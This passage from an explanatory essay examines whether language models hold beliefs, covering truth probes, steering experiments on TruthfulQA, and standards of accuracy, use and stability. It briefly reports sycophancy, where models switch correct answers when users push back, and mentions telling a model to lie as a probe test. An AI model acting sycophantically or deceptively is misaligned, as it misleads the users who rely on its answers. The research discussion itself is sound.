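If D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the edit raises D for the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means the edit didn't change D, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The effect for true statements is calculated the same way, except that the edit is meant to lower D.

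| Training data | Type of direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
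| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Logistic regression is the usual way to train a linear probe. The difference of averages points from the average false statement to the average true one. All three types of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of averages had a much larger effect on the smaller model's answer.

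The rows for likely and unlikely text are the most informative control. The passages stated no facts, and each ended with either the word the model ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Yet adding the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of passage moved false statements about 70% of the way to "true".

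Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth among the Spanish statements had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the larger model gave to the text. A direction for likelihood could therefore have much of the same effect as one for truth. The directions from the cities data had larger effects, which suggests that likelihood isn't the whole explanation. But the edits weren't matched for size, because each was just large enough to turn an average negative example into an average positive one according to its own probe.

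Negated statements would better separate truth from likelihood. For negated Spanish statements, the correlation between the two was −0.89, because the model still assigns a high probability to the usual translation after "does not mean". Adding a truth direction should push these statements towards "true" as well, but there is no reason to expect a likelihood direction to do so.

### Truth or the answer word

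Even a direction unrelated to likelihood might only control which label the model gives. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on plain statements with no request for a label, and they edited the activations at the end of the statement rather than where the model answers. Both choices count against the simplest version of this worry. But a model could compute a verdict at the end of every statement and use it only to answer true-or-false questions, not in the other ways we expect a belief to be used.

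High success rates in steering don't establish whether a model uses truth representations the way beliefs are used. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along truth directions switched the label in almost all cases for every model tested except Qwen. But the researchers searched for the layer and strength that switched the most labels in each model, so the result mainly shows that a combination with this effect exists.

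*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a pattern that an answer bias would produce. The true answer in its task was either 1 or 0. Without steering, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answered truthfully 24% of the time when the truth was 1 and 70% of the time when it was 0. Steering one way made truthful answers more common when the truth was 1 and less common when it was 0, and steering the other way did the reverse. The two rates moved in opposite directions at all nine steering strengths that changed them.

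A model would behave this way if it had simply become more inclined to answer "1", or if it had come to represent the answer as 1 on every trial. A researcher could tell which happened by changing what the answers stand for. Suppose "A" means true in half the prompts and false in the other half. An edit that changes what the model represents as true should favour "A" in one half and "B" in the other, whereas a bias towards one letter would favour that letter throughout.

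### Making a model's answers more truthful

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steered models as the models wrote whole answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to invite common misconceptions. It edited the outputs of attention heads, the separate attention mechanisms that run in parallel in each layer.

Their method has three steps:

1. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. The best head in LLaMA 7B allowed 83.3% accuracy.
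2. Select the heads with the most accurate probes. The researchers settled on 48.
3. Each time the model produces a token, change the output x of each selected head to x + ασθ, where θ is that head's truthful direction, σ is how much its outputs normally vary along θ, and α is the strength of the edit.

These are the results in percent. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

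| Model | Direction | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Random | 32.3 | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | Probe weights | 36.3 | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | Difference of averages | 45.1 | 42.3 | 28.8 |
| Alpaca | None | 32.7 | 32.5 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca | Difference of averages | 66.6 | 65.1 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | None | 55.6 | 51.5 | 33.3 |
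| Vicuna | Difference of averages | 88.6 | 74.0 | 38.9 |

Random directions made almost no difference, so the effect depends on the direction chosen. "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer, so Li and colleagues multiply truthfulness by informativeness. Dividing this combined score by the truthfulness score shows that the informativeness of Vicuna's answers fell from 93% to 84%. Alpaca's fell only from 99% to 98%, so evasive answers can't explain its improvement.

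The multiple-choice score measures how often the model gives a truthful answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. Alpaca's score rose by only 4 points, while the share of truthful answers it wrote doubled. The improvement may therefore have come more from a change in the kind of answer the model tends to write than from a better ranking of given answers.

The edits also affected unrelated text, so they fell far short of meeting Harding's control condition. Vicuna's average loss on ordinary web pages rose from 2.63 to 3.36. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 7% to 3.5%.

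If the direction marks claims as true, it is unclear why the method works. The edit is the same whatever the model is writing, so if the model has begun to write a misconception, marking it as true should not lead the model to write something else. The result makes more sense if the direction affects how strongly the model aims to give true answers, or what kind of text it is continuing. Either way, the model needs some information about which answers are true, so the experiment is indirect evidence that it has this information, but the information need not be stored in the edited direction. Li and colleagues make no claim about what the edit does to the model's representations.

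*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 3 along a truthful direction made it more accurate both before and after a user challenged its answer, but hardly changed how often it switched answers when challenged. Steering along a separate sycophancy direction greatly reduced the switching, with little effect on accuracy. The paper attributes the two behaviours to different mechanisms, although about a third of the 32 heads selected for each direction were the same. The steering results are what one would expect if a model's answers depend both on what it represents as true and on how much it defers to the user.

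### When nobody asks what is true

A belief should also affect behaviour on tasks that don't mention truth. Li and colleagues took the directions they had fitted on TruthfulQA and applied them unchanged to three other sets of questions. The share of questions on which LLaMA 7B ranked the right answer highest rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains are small, and the comparison doesn't include random directions.

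Beliefs also support inferences. Someone who stops believing that all of Anna's cats are black should become less sure that her cat Tom is black. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested something similar in models. When the researchers moved a premise's representation along a direction found by a probe, the representation of a related hypothesis also moved along that direction, though the premise only partly determined its final position. This is closer to the role of a belief than a switched label is, because the model appears to carry a truth value from one claim to another.

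However, the researchers used the same kind of direction to make the edit and to measure its effect. If the direction encodes a property other than truth, that property might be spreading from sentence to sentence instead. An unrelated hypothesis would be a useful control, since the edit should not change its measured value.

A test of decisions must account for the model's unknown aims. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use methods from economics to do this in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, and present their work as a way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then check whether any rational agent, whatever its aims, could believe the stated probabilities and make those decisions.

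One check uses the fact that the advantage of one option over another is always a linear function of the probability p:

advantage = p × (advantage if the patient is ill) + (1 − p) × (advantage if the patient is well).

The aims determine the two advantages in brackets. Whatever the advantages are, the total can only rise steadily with p, fall steadily or stay the same, as in the umbrella table. So if a model becomes more likely to recommend treatment as p rises from 10% to 40% and less likely as p rises from 40% to 80%, its stated probabilities can't be the beliefs behind its decisions.

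Another check is whether the decisions reflect information that the stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having the disease, and 30 of them have it. It recommends treatment for 24 of the 30 who are ill and 14 of the 70 who are well. If 30% were its degree of belief for each patient, it should have recommended treatment about equally often in both groups. The model must have used information that it didn't report.

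Yamin and colleagues applied the checks to probabilities that models stated in words, but they note that the method works for probabilities obtained in any way, so a researcher could apply it to a probe's output. Passing wouldn't prove much on its own, because an agent that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the second check. A probe that is always right also passes it, because the truth adds nothing once the probe's output is known. But a probe that fails either check isn't measuring the degree of belief that guides a rational agent's decisions.

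### Whose belief does the probe read?

A probe's output for a sentence can change with the surrounding text, and often it should. For example, if a prompt describes a world in which Paris is in Spain, "Paris is in France" is false in that world. But the probe may then be detecting what is true in the story, what the writer thinks, or what the model is likely to generate, any of which may differ from what the model believes about the actual Paris.

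Some changes are harder to justify. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tried three probing methods on four models and found that irrelevant context still had a sizeable effect on where a sentence fell along the probes' directions. A remark about the weather shouldn't affect whether a model represents "Paris is in France" as true. Either such remarks do change what the model represents as true, or the direction also picks up something else. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that adding context rotated the directions that separate true statements from false ones, so a fixed probe may give a different reading even if the model still classifies the statement the same way.

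*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a truth probe trained on plain statements to examine models playing characters from earlier eras. The researchers first tested the probe on ordinary true and false statements in chat format. It separated them almost as well as a probe trained in that format, but all its scores had shifted. The researchers therefore compared the scores of different statements and didn't treat any single score as "true" or "false".

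They also found that the direction for what people of an era believed was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. A model can apparently represent what its character would endorse separately from what is true. But they caution that the truth probe might track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief.

Telling a model to lie can show whether a probe reads the true answer or the answer the model is about to give. The two are always the same when the model answers truthfully, so a probe trained only on truthful answers could be reading either. When the model is told to lie, the reading of a probe for truth should stay the same, while that of a probe for the coming answer should reverse.

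### A test of all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They used linear probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as uniformity. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

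This is the most direct support so far for the view that models have belief-like representations. The result does not fully establish use, because a direction that only biased the model's answers would also reliably change its behaviour. To meet the standard in full, the behaviour must change as it would if the model's belief had changed, which tests with opposite aims or reversed labels would check. The result for uniformity depends, as before, on how well the directions work in domains the probes were not trained on.

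### Belief or acceptance

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief. It might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent while privately doubting it.

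Like beliefs, states of acceptance can be mostly accurate and fairly coherent, cover many subjects and guide what someone does. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that designing a dataset to detect it would be a research project in itself.

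Such a dataset could start with pairs of prompts that give the same evidence but differ in stakes. For example, a model could read a recipe that doesn't list peanuts, then advise either an ordinary guest or one with a severe peanut allergy. A probe for belief should give "the dish contains no peanuts" the same score in both cases. If the score is lower for the guest with the allergy, the state looks more like acceptance. Adding evidence, such as a note that the kitchen also uses peanuts, should lower the score for both guests.

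This case would be hard to settle from behaviour alone. A model that is 95% sure the dish is safe might reasonably recommend it to one guest and not to the other, because a mistake would be much worse for the second. Its advice would change with the stakes even though its belief did not. Reading the state directly could show whether it had changed. So acceptance is a good reason to vary the contexts in which researchers use probes, but not to put behaviour first.

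Friedman and Duede also raise the possibility of fragmented beliefs. People sometimes have information available for one purpose but not for another, as when someone can type a PIN but can't recite it. A model might likewise use a fact to answer a direct question but not to make a plan. It could then fail the uniformity standard and still have beliefs, and researchers who probed it in only one kind of context would miss the fragmentation. But fragmentation can also be used to excuse any inconsistency. To test for fragmentation, researchers would have to say in advance which contexts draw on the same fragment.

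As a remedy, they propose starting with severe tests of behaviour across many realistic contexts and using internal methods alongside them. They compare this with an argument in neuroscience that studying the brain requires studying behaviour.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Simon Goldstein and Levinstein, already accepts part of this. It holds that having beliefs and desires takes both internal representations and stable dispositions to act, and it finds strong evidence for the representations but inconclusive evidence for the dispositions. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can form rich plans, but it is unclear whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to start. Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein as saying that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than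 for humans, while access to the models' internals is perfect. Smolin and Wilder's results, described earlier, weaken the first claim.

Another reply is to set a weaker standard for belief. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, and Mendozza and Søgaard say their results fit a minimal version of this view. A minimal functionalist could count a state as a belief if it responds to evidence and guides output, even if it varies somewhat with the stakes. That may be a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't help an auditor. A model that treats "this action is unsafe" as true only when little is at stake will behave very differently from one that treats it as true in every context, even if we call both states beliefs.

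### Stability over time

The four standards apply to a model at a single moment, but we also expect people's beliefs to stay largely the same from day to day and to change for good reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein consider adding a standard for beliefs over time but leave the question open. Philosophers disagree more about how beliefs should change over time than about how they should fit together at one time, and methods for tracking a model's beliefs were still immature when they wrote.

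The usual rule for changing one's beliefs is conditionalization. On learning E, one's new probability for a claim A should equal the old probability of A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E).

Suppose a model assigns rain a probability of 30%, and assigns dark clouds a probability of 80% if it rains and 20% if it doesn't. After the model reads that there are dark clouds, its probability for rain should rise to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. Information that has no bearing on a claim shouldn't change the claim's probability. Irrelevant context does change the outputs of truth probes, so the model also fails to meet this standard, unless the probes are at fault.

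Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require stability during training, when the model's weights are changing. They find it more reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, where the weights are fixed and the model learns only from the text. Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) don't build persistence into the concept of belief. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, they treat beliefs as internal representations that emerge in response to a given input.

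*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* emphasises that stability is also different from confidence. A model might give a claim a probability of 99% and abandon it at the first objection, or give it 70% and keep that estimate through a long argument. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, ask whether models have anything like the commitments on which people build a worldview, which usually resist debunking. Resistance isn't always good, since a model that never changed its mind would be stable but would ignore evidence. A useful standard would require a state to stay the same under mere pressure, irrelevant remarks and changes in the stakes, but to change when the evidence changes. It would also be hard to dismiss a state that met this standard as mere acceptance.
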